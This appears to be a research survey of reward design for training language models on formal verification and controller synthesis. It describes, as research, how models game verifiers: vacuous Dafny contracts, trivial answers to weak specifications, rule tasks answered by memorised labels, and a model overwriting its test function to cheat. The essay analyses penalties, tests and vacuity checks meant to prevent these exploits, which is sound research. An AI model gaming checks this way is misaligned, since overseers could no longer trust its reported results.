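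Adding the strength reward lowered the largest model's verification rate from 92.6% to 85.9% and raised its share of strong contracts from 37.3% to 55.3%. Assuming all the strong contracts also verified, they rose from 40% to 64% of the verified programs.

Yan and colleagues write that the share of strong contracts kept falling when they rewarded verification alone. But the final share they report is slightly above the starting share at every model size, so the decline probably followed an early improvement.

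The strength reward is only as demanding as its reference contracts, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of those. If a reference omits something important, the model can omit it too and still get the full reward. Models sometimes did better than the references. In the princess example, the model trained with the strength reward also covered grids without a princess, which the reference excludes.

The verification reward may also make the model less likely to produce new guarantees. Yan and colleagues looked for guarantees that added something to everything the model had produced in 128 attempts before reinforcement learning. Their main model produced at least one for about 8% of the programs. A variant trained without the verification reward did so for more than 17%. It had a similar share of strong contracts and did modestly worse on verification.

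### Testing contracts against wrong outputs

Huang and colleagues tried to prevent empty contracts from the start. Their reward is zero if the model changes the program, inserts an `assume` statement (which Dafny accepts without proof), or writes a trivial contract such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. The usual reward adds up as follows:

- 0.05 for output that contains usable Dafny code
- 0.15 if the code compiles
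- 0.30 if it verifies
- up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects

Without the penalty, an empty contract that verifies would score 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiles but fails verification would score 0.20. Huang and colleagues added the penalty as a precaution, because a model might settle on empty contracts and take many updates to move away from them. Their ablations don't test the penalty, so they don't show how often the model would have written such contracts without it. A filter that recognises only particular expressions could also miss an equally empty guarantee such as "11 is greater than 10", which would then still score 0.50.

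The last part of the reward measures completeness with tests. Huang and colleagues run the original program on inputs that a language model generates and record the correct outputs. The language model then generates plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs. Because the programs are deterministic, they can't produce these outputs, so a good contract should reject them.

One method returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The wrong outputs are 14, 100 and 3 for the array [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for an empty array. A contract that guarantees only "the result is at least as large as every element" for non-empty arrays rejects only the 3 and scores 0.625. Adding "the result is an element of the array" also rules out 14 and 100, which raises the score to 0.875. To get the remaining 0.125, the model has to describe the result for an empty array.

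This reward can continue to rise after a reference-based reward reaches its maximum. Another method searches a list for a given name and reports whether it found it. The reference contract requires only that a positive answer be correct, and it rejects 2 of 8 wrong outputs. A model trained with a reward like the one in *Re:Form* added a condition about the first item in the list. This made its contract stronger than the reference and earned the full reward, but the contract rejected only 5 of the 8 outputs. The model trained with tests wrote a condition that covers every item and requires both positive and negative answers to be correct, and its contract rejected all 8.

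Huang and colleagues retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model without the tests and, separately, without the verification reward to find out what each contributes. They evaluated the retrained models on 232 longer programs from a different source.

| Training | Programs that verify | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1.72% | 17.80% |
| Full reward | 4.42% | 22.24% |
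| Without the tests | Below 4.42% | 19.11% |
| Without the verification reward | Below 1.72% | 29.42% |

Without the tests, the contracts rejected fewer wrong outputs, although still more than before reinforcement learning. Without the verification reward, the model exploited the tests. Its contracts rejected more wrong outputs than those of any other version, but its programs mostly didn't satisfy them. In the extreme case, the contract `ensures false` would reject every output, right or wrong.

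The figures for rejected outputs seem to include contracts that failed verification. With the full reward, only 4.42% of the programs passed verification, so verified contracts could account for at most 4.42 of the 22.24 percentage points. A higher score on this measure is therefore weak evidence that the model writes more contracts that are both correct and strong.

Verification also improved, which is better evidence that the tests help. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the full reward raised the verification rate from about 5.4% to 10.4%, more than the reference-based reward did. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the way Dafny checks method calls. Dafny verifies a caller using the called method's contract rather than its code, so the caller may become impossible to verify if that contract is too weak. In programs with several methods, the model can therefore lose its reward by weakening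 a contract. The protection is limited, since a caller with an almost empty contract needs few guarantees from the methods it calls.

Huang and colleagues spent only about $250 building 58,256 tests for 5,002 programs. They can run a test only if Dafny can execute the contract, which rules out some kinds of conditions. Checking the tests by formal proof would avoid this restriction, but it took about eight times as long on average. The tests are also finite in number, so a contract that rejects all of them may still allow other wrong outputs.

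### Weak contracts that the model didn't write

Protecting the contract from changes doesn't help if the contract is weak to begin with. For *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, an MIT master's thesis, Tan (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny code for fixed contracts. The tasks came from a Dafny translation of APPS, a collection of programming problems. The reward was 1 for a verified program, 0.1 for one that compiled but did not verify, and 0 for anything else. A program also scored 0 if it changed the contract or switched off verification.

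The average reward on 265 held-out tasks rose from 0.022 before training to a peak of 0.581, and ended at 0.539. Tan inspected the model's answers to five of these tasks and found that some contracts allowed the model to avoid the intended problem. One contract required only a result of at least zero, and the model returned zero.

Another contract defined a function that computed the required farm area, and the model just called it. The answer was correct, so this is less clearly an exploit. The task was still poor training material because the contract already contained the solution.

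Tan calls a pass a "strict success" if the contract is unchanged and the program contains no forbidden shortcuts. Returning zero meets both conditions, so it would count as a strict success. Five tasks are also too few to estimate how much of the final reward came from weak contracts.

For the next experiment, Tan used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate tasks for difficulty, how well the contract matched the English problem, and how much of the solution the contract revealed. Tan used these ratings to filter a larger collection, keeping 1,149 of 2,334 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS. After training on the filtered tasks, the model ended with a held-out reward of 0.097.

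The fall from 53.9% to 9.7% therefore doesn't measure how much of the earlier success was exploitation. Several things changed at once:

- **Difficulty:** the filter removed the easiest tasks even if their contracts were sound.
- **Sources:** only 41 of the 230 new test tasks came from APPS.
- **Output format:** the model now had to return its code in separate fields of a JSON object, a structured text format.
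- **Training stability:** the reward on the filtered tasks peaked at 0.247 and then fell. The reward on the training tasks fell as well, so this was probably not overfitting.

The peaks were 58.1% and 24.7%, a much smaller gap. Before reinforcement learning on either set, the reward was 0.003 on the filtered tasks and 0.022 on the original ones, so the filtered tasks or their format were already harder for the model.

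The percentages are also average rewards, although the thesis's abstract describes the 9.7% as a pass rate. A program that compiles but fails verification earns 0.1, so an average reward of 0.539 means that between 49% and 54% of the programs passed verification. An average of 0.097 could come entirely from programs that only compiled, so the pass rate could be anywhere from 0% to 9.7%.

Harder tasks also slow learning. Tan's method compares eight attempts at the same task, and a task provides no signal if all eight earn the same reward. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and failures earn nothing, the chance of a useful comparison is

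1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

This is about 99% when p is one half and about 8% when p is 1%. Tasks with weak contracts gave the model early successes to learn from, and removing those tasks left it with fewer such successes. A lower score after filtering can therefore reflect slower learning as well as lost exploits.

In a later experiment, Tan allowed up to four attempts per task and showed the model Dafny's error messages after each failure. The model finished with 31.1% verified on the filtered tasks. It was also much larger, with 30 billion parameters, and Tan changed the reward, so the improvement can't be attributed to the feedback alone. In a logged sample of 320 validation runs, 90 succeeded, 87 of them on the first attempt.

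A cleaner test of the filter would run the first trained model on held-out APPS tasks that the filter kept and on ones that it removed, matched for difficulty. If the model did much better on the removed tasks, the difference would be an estimate of how much it had relied on weak contracts.

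## Does a vacuity check in the reward close the loophole?

A vacuity check in the reward would stop a model from earning reward with an arbiter that never accepts a request. It wouldn't catch an arbiter that accepts one request, grants it and then stays idle forever. It would also reject some controllers that work correctly.

These conclusions come from working through examples, because as of early October 2026 no published experiment seems to have put a vacuity check into a temporal-logic reward. Bacchiani measures vacuity only after training. Mali and Karfa propose a vacuity metric for generated hardware assertions and suggest sending the vacuous ones back to a language model for repair. ProofLoop, described in *From Language to Logic* (2026), already works this way. It runs a vacuity analysis on every assertion that the formal tool JasperGold doesn't refute, and the language model revises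 its work for up to three rounds. The feedback changes the assertion but not the model's weights.

### Three ways to put the check in the reward

A designer could use the check in at least three ways:

- A gate pays 1 if the controller satisfies every rule and none of the passes is vacuous. Otherwise it pays 0.
- A penalty pays 1 for each satisfied rule and subtracts λ if that pass is vacuous.
- A witness list pays 1 if the controller satisfies every rule and the model checker also finds certain executions that the designer named in advance, such as one with an accepted request and its grant.

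The penalty parameter λ should lie between 0 and 1. At 1, a vacuous pass receives no reward. Above 1, it receives less than a violation, so a model could raise its score by breaking the rule.

The table shows what the five kinds of useless arbiter would earn on a specification with one rule.

| Design | Gate | Penalty | Witness list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ready never on | 0 | 1 − λ | 0 |
| 2. Grant always on | 0 | 1 − λ | 0 only if the list includes a step without a grant |
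| 3. The arbiter stops accepting requests, so the assumption fails | 0 | 1 − λ | 0 only if the list includes an execution with endless accepted requests |
| 4. A constraint removes all requests | 0 | 1 − λ | 0 |
| 5. A deadlock follows every accepted request | 0 with NuSMV's standard LTL check | 1 − λ | 0 if the witness must contain the grant |

The gate does best here, but it gives the fourth and fifth designs zero only because the constraint removes every accepted request. A generator that is allowed to write constraints can leave in just the few executions needed to pass the check.

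The gate and the penalty need one extra run of the model checker for each elementary statement in a rule, which is 3 extra runs for the arbiter's rule. The 15 driving rules of Yang and colleagues contain 43 elementary statements, so a full check would take up to 58 runs per controller instead of 15. For ten responses to one prompt, the total would rise from 150 runs to as many as 580. A witness list adds one run per witness.

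A training loop can save time by testing only the rules that a controller passes, and a gate can stop at the first vacuous pass. Confirming a vacuous pass can still take a very long time, so the designer needs to set a time limit and decide how to score tests that exceed it. A model may learn to write controllers that are too large to test if unfinished tests count as successes, but useful controllers lose reward for being complicated if those tests count as failures.

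Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, had to make a similar choice. They train language models to translate English into SystemVerilog assertions, and their checker compares each assertion with a reference. A check takes seconds, but the tool can't judge assertions with unbounded "eventually" conditions, and some runs time out. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the reward is

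- 1.0 for an assertion equivalent to the reference
- 0.6 for a weaker one
- 0.4 for a stronger one
- 0.15 for a well-formed one that the checker can't judge
- 0 for anything else.

This comparison resembles the strength reward that Yan and colleagues used for Dafny contracts and isn't a vacuity check. Every reference implies the constant "true", so an assertion consisting only of "true" should count as weaker and earn 0.6. In Zou and colleagues' main method, the same numbers only weight the training samples. A weak assertion matters less there, because the student model's target for each token comes from the predictions of a larger model that is given the reference.

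A gate also makes rewards rarer. Suppose a model writes an idle arbiter in 2% of its attempts and a useful one in 0.1%. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains at least one rewarded arbiter is about 16% without the gate and 0.8% with it. A penalty with λ below 1 keeps rewards more frequent, but the model will probably learn to write idle arbiters first.

### An arbiter that serves one request

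The following arbiter accepts a request only at step 0:

```
ASSIGN
  init(ready) := TRUE;
  next(ready) := FALSE;
  init(grant) := FALSE;
  next(grant) := req & ready;
```

It differs from the working arbiter in one line. If a request comes at step 0, the arbiter grants it at step 1, and it ignores all later requests. It satisfies G((req ∧ ready) → X grant), and every substitution test fails, as it should for a non-vacuous pass:

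| Replacement | Stricter formula | Execution that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| grant by false | G ¬(req ∧ ready) | A request comes at step 0 |
| req by true | G(ready → X grant) | No request comes at step 0 |
| ready by true | G(req → X grant) | A request comes at step 1 |

The gate and the penalty therefore give this arbiter full reward. A witness list that requires a step without a grant and an accepted request with its grant also gives it full reward.

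A substitution test finds no vacuity if the replaced part mattered at even one moment in one execution, so it doesn't measure how often the part matters. Bacchiani's vacuity score measures frequency, but it counts executions, not requests. If every client makes a request at step 0, the one-request arbiter gets a score of 0, the best possible, even if it then ignores a thousand requests in each execution.

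Adding the rule GF ready excludes this arbiter, because ready must now be true infinitely often. But an arbiter can still satisfy both rules by raising ready once every million steps and granting any request that arrives at that moment. The three tests in the table fail for the same reasons as before, and replacing ready by false in the new rule gives a formula that nothing satisfies. A client that repeats its request at every step may wait almost a million steps for a grant. The designer could replace a million with any other number, so no vacuity check on these rules limits the delay.

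A learner may have little reason to write such an arbiter. The one-request arbiter is simpler than the working one, but an arbiter that counts to a million needs 20 bits of memory. Once GF ready is required, one of the simplest remaining designs turns ready on and off at alternate steps, which would suit many clients. Rare service becomes attractive if the reward also penalizes power use or each grant.

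The designer can exclude rare service with

G(ready ∨ X ready),

which says that ready is never off for two steps in a row. The working arbiter satisfies this rule, since it switches ready off for only one step after each accepted request. This is an ordinary rule about service, though, and the model checker can test it without any vacuity check. Rewarding an arbiter for having more witnesses wouldn't replace the rule, because in synthesis that preference can favour ever longer waits.

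### Correct controllers that fail the check

The gate also makes the opposite mistake. The fine-tuned right-turn controller of Yang and colleagues turns right when no car is coming from the left and no pedestrian is on the right, and otherwise it stops. Suppose that the road is sometimes clear and sometimes blocked, and that both situations keep recurring. The controller then satisfies all 15 driving rules, 13 of them vacuously:

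- Rules 2, 3, 12 and 14 restrict left turns and going straight, and this car does neither.
- Rule 6 requires one of four actions at every step. The car uses only two, so the rule would still hold without the others.
- Rules 11 and 15 forbid a right turn in front of a car from the left when the light isn't green or there is a stop sign. The controller never makes such a turn, whatever the light or sign.
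- Rules 1, 4, 7, 8, 10 and 13 require the car to stop or to move at some point after a trigger. The car keeps doing both, with or without the trigger.

Only rules 5 and 9, which directly forbid unsafe right turns, pass non-vacuously. The gate would give this controller no reward. To get one, the controller would at least have to use all four actions, including turning left and going straight, even though the task is to turn right.

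The penalty doesn't solve the problem either. The table compares three responses to the instruction "turn right" while a traffic light keeps changing.

| Controller | Rules satisfied | Vacuous passes | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns right when the way is clear, otherwise stops | 15 | 13 | 15 − 13λ |
| Goes straight on green when the way is clear, otherwise stops | 15 | 13 | 15 − 13λ |
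| Always stops | 12 | 12 | 12 − 12λ |

The penalty ranks both moving cars above the parked one, but it doesn't distinguish the car that turns right from the one that ignores the instruction. A large λ could also favour a dangerous controller. One that breaks six rules and passes only three of the other nine vacuously would score 9 − 3λ, which is higher than 15 − 13λ when λ is above 0.6.

A designer could limit the check to the rules that matter for a right turn, but choosing those rules requires the same knowledge of the task as writing a witness list.

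### Paying an agent to approach a hazard

Some triggers are events that an agent should avoid. In one of the grid tasks that Bacchiani audited, an enemy moves around the grid, and the specification includes

G(enemy_near → F enemy_far),

An agent that keeps its distance from the start vacuously satisfies the rule "whenever the enemy is near, it must later be far away", while one that walks up to the enemy and then retreats satisfies it non-vacuously. If the reward required non-vacuous satisfaction, only the second agent would receive it, although that agent takes an unnecessary risk of colliding with the enemy. In the Taxi task, where every trained policy avoided the maintenance warning, the same requirement would reward the taxi for setting the warning off.

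The arbiter's rule has the same form, but its trigger is a request, which the arbiter is meant to serve. The formula contains no information about whether a trigger is desirable, so a vacuity check can't distinguish the two cases.

When two policies perform equally well, Bacchiani advises preferring the one that exercises the rule, or retraining towards it. This makes sense for the reset rule in FrozenLake, but it could be bad advice for the enemy rule. Bacchiani also recommends adding tests or scenarios that force the trigger, which is safer. If some episodes begin with the enemy already nearby, the agent has to learn the response and gets no reward for seeking out the danger. This works only for triggers that the designer can impose. The designer can't force the arbiter's trigger without overriding the arbiter, because the trigger includes the arbiter's own ready signal.

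### Can designers list the required witnesses?

Designers could address these problems by listing the executions that must exist for each task, since they know what the task is for. For a right turn, the list would include one in which the car turns right. The correct controller would pass, while the parked car and the car that goes straight would fail. Designers can leave hazards off the list, so the agent has no reason to approach them. A task-specific requirement can be written in one line, like the rule G F turn_left in Yang and colleagues' sample file for left turns.

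This is probably the best of the three designs, but a list of finite witnesses can't exclude every arbiter that eventually stops working. If a working arbiter can produce every witness on the list within K steps, so can an arbiter that works properly for K steps and then stops forever. For example, requiring two grants instead of one excludes the arbiter that stops after one request but admits one that stops after two.

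Requiring an infinite witness, such as an execution in which the arbiter accepts requests forever, helps only a little, because the arbiter can keep accepting requests from clients whose first request comes at step 0 and ignore all others.

A stronger check asks for a witness from every state that the system can reach. In CTL, the branching-time logic that NuSMV also supports, the arbiter's condition is

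AG EF (req ∧ ready),

A vacuity check can require that, from every reachable state, some continuation leads to an accepted request. Any arbiter that permanently stops accepting requests fails this check, including the one that serves only early clients. The check takes one extra run. But it requires only that service remain possible, so an arbiter that is ready once in a million steps still passes.

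To guarantee service, the designer has to describe what happens on every execution. For the right turn, a suitable rule is

GF(¬car from left ∧ ¬pedestrian at right) → GF turn right,

Consider the specification "if the way is clear again and again, the car turns right again and again". The controller can't make the assumption false, because cars and pedestrians don't depend on it in this environment model. The reply therefore succeeds to the extent that the designer turns the witnesses into guarantees, with time limits where delays matter. This takes considerable extra work if a model trains on many tasks, and a designer may forget a requirement. If the trained model wrote the list instead, the loopholes of a model writing its own specification would return.

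### Checks on the specification before training

A designer can do some of this work before training, when a check has to run once per specification instead of once per sample. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* defines an inherently vacuous specification as one that is equivalent to a stricter version of itself:

φ ≡ ∀x φ[ψ ← x] for some subformula ψ.

One of its examples is

G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant).

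A system is always either busy or not busy, so the formula means GF grant, and the signal busy makes no difference. People can also write such formulas by mistake. A beginner who wants to say "once the error signal is on, it stays on" might write G(error → (error U error)), which is true of every execution.

Under the paper's second definition, a specification is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. The two definitions are equivalent. The first clearly implies the second. For the other direction, suppose that for each subformula there is some system in which that subformula matters. These systems can be combined into one that can start in any of them. Every subformula matters in the combined system, so it satisfies the specification non-vacuously. The argument requires systems with more than one possible execution.

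If a specification is inherently vacuous, every controller that satisfies it does so vacuously, so a gate that applies the same test never rewards any controller. Redundant rules also distort a reward that counts satisfied rules, because a controller gets extra points for rules that follow from others. The paper cites an experiment on a real hardware block with 50 formulas, in which 9 out of a set of 17 were redundant.

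Maoz and Shalom's *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (2020) develops such checks for GR(1), the restricted form of LTL that many synthesis tools accept. Their method can flag whole elements of a specification, or single values in a variable's domain, that add nothing to it, and it computes a "vacuity core" that narrows down the cause. The paper reports that vacuities are common in benchmark specifications from the literature, that the tool finds them efficiently, and that removing vacuous elements may make synthesis significantly faster. The method wouldn't flag the arbiter's rule, which has no redundant part but still allows an idle arbiter.

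A different check in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* does address the idle arbiter. It tests whether any controller can satisfy the stricter version of the specification. If one can, that controller satisfies the original vacuously, so the designer learns before training that a vacuous solution exists. The table shows this check applied to the arbiter, assuming that requests can come at any time and that the arbiter sets ready before it reads req.

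| Specification | Vacuous solutions include |
|---|---|
| G((req ∧ ready) → X grant) | Ready always off; grant always on; ready always on with correct grants |
| The same, with GF ready | Grant always on; ready always on with correct grants |
| The same, with GF ready and G(¬(req ∧ ready) → X ¬grant) | Ready always on with correct grants |

With all three rules, the only vacuous solutions left are arbiters that accept every request and grant it at the next step. These arbiters are useful, but the check flags them because a ready signal that is always on makes no difference. A vacuity check during training would therefore only penalize useful arbiters here. The arbiter that is ready once in a million steps satisfies all three rules non-vacuously, so the designer still needs G(ready ∨ X ready) to exclude it.

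In the worst case, the check's running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, as does the time needed to decide whether any controller can satisfy the specification. For specifications that a synthesis tool can handle, running the check once may still take less computation than adding vacuity tests to thousands of training samples.

### Keeping the environment outside the model's reach

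These checks work only if the model can't change the environment or the assumptions afterwards. In the driving study by Yang and colleagues, the language model can't delete the transition on which a pedestrian appears, but the people who write the environment model can still forget to include it. A conservative option described in the paper is to avoid such omissions by allowing transitions between every pair of states and removing no states. This requires much more computation for verification and can also make sound controllers fail verification, because it allows unrealistic executions, such as a pedestrian blocking the road forever.

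Fixing the environment closes the fourth route and most of the fifth if the pipeline accepts only assignments to the controller's outputs. It doesn't close the first route. A handshake or a fairness condition in the fixed environment can also still let the controller suppress requests or discard executions.

When a model returns a whole file, audits like those in the Dafny systems enforce this separation by comparing the file with the original. But Tan warns that programs can change the effective verification problem, still pass the anti-cheating checks, and contribute to a rising average reward.

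### Evidence from training on other tasks

The closest training experiment, reported in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026), doesn't use temporal logic. It gave language models descriptions of trains, each labelled eastbound or westbound, and asked for a rule that explains the labels. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it carries a red car". Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A verifier accepts such a list if it checks only whether the answer gives the right labels.

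Helff and colleagues' stricter verifier renames all the trains and cars, then tests the same answer again. An answer that states a real rule still works, but one that lists the old names fails. On 1,000 tasks, GPT-5-nano gave 368 answers that passed the simple check and failed the stricter one. The models that the researchers believed had not been trained on verifier-based rewards gave no such answers.

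They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B, an open language model, that differed only in the verifier behind the reward. With the simple verifier, the model's scores on the simple and stricter checks diverged after about 250 steps. By step 500, the simple score was about 3.5 points higher, out of a maximum of 10. With the stricter verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

This is good evidence that changing the verifier can prevent a shortcut from developing, but it covers only one kind of task and one fairly small model. The result may not carry over to vacuity checks. The stricter verifier doesn't reject correct answers, because every real rule still holds after the renaming, but a vacuity gate rejects the correct right-turn controller. The gap measures only shortcuts that the stricter verifier can detect. A shortcut that passed both verifiers would leave the gap at zero, just as the one-request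 arbiter passes both the model checker and the vacuity check.

A second experiment, on programming problems, compared subtracting a penalty from the reward for suspicious samples with dropping those samples from training. Researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open language model, in a setting where it could overwrite the function that tested its code. Without a countermeasure, the trained model cheated on about 79% of held-out problems. With a perfectly accurate detector, penalties reduced cheating to about 0% and dropping samples reduced it to 0.9%. With less accurate detectors, penalties prevented more cheating, but dropping samples did slightly less damage to the model's coding ability.

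For vacuity, this suggests treating the two kinds of evidence differently. A missing witness that the task clearly requires is a good reason for a penalty. A general vacuity warning is often a false alarm, and penalizing it would teach the model to avoid correct right turns, so it would probably be safer to drop the sample or set it aside for human review.

In one failed run of the programming experiment, the penalty for cheating was too small. The detector caught 90% of the cheating. A cheating answer received a reward of 0.5 when caught and 3.5 when missed, for an average of 0.8, which was more than the 0.5 for an honest wrong answer. A larger penalty that reduced the reward for a caught answer to −0.5 would have lowered the average to −0.1.

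That remedy works because the detector missed cheating answers at random. A vacuity check misses the one-request arbiter every time, so the arbiter never receives the penalty, however large it is.
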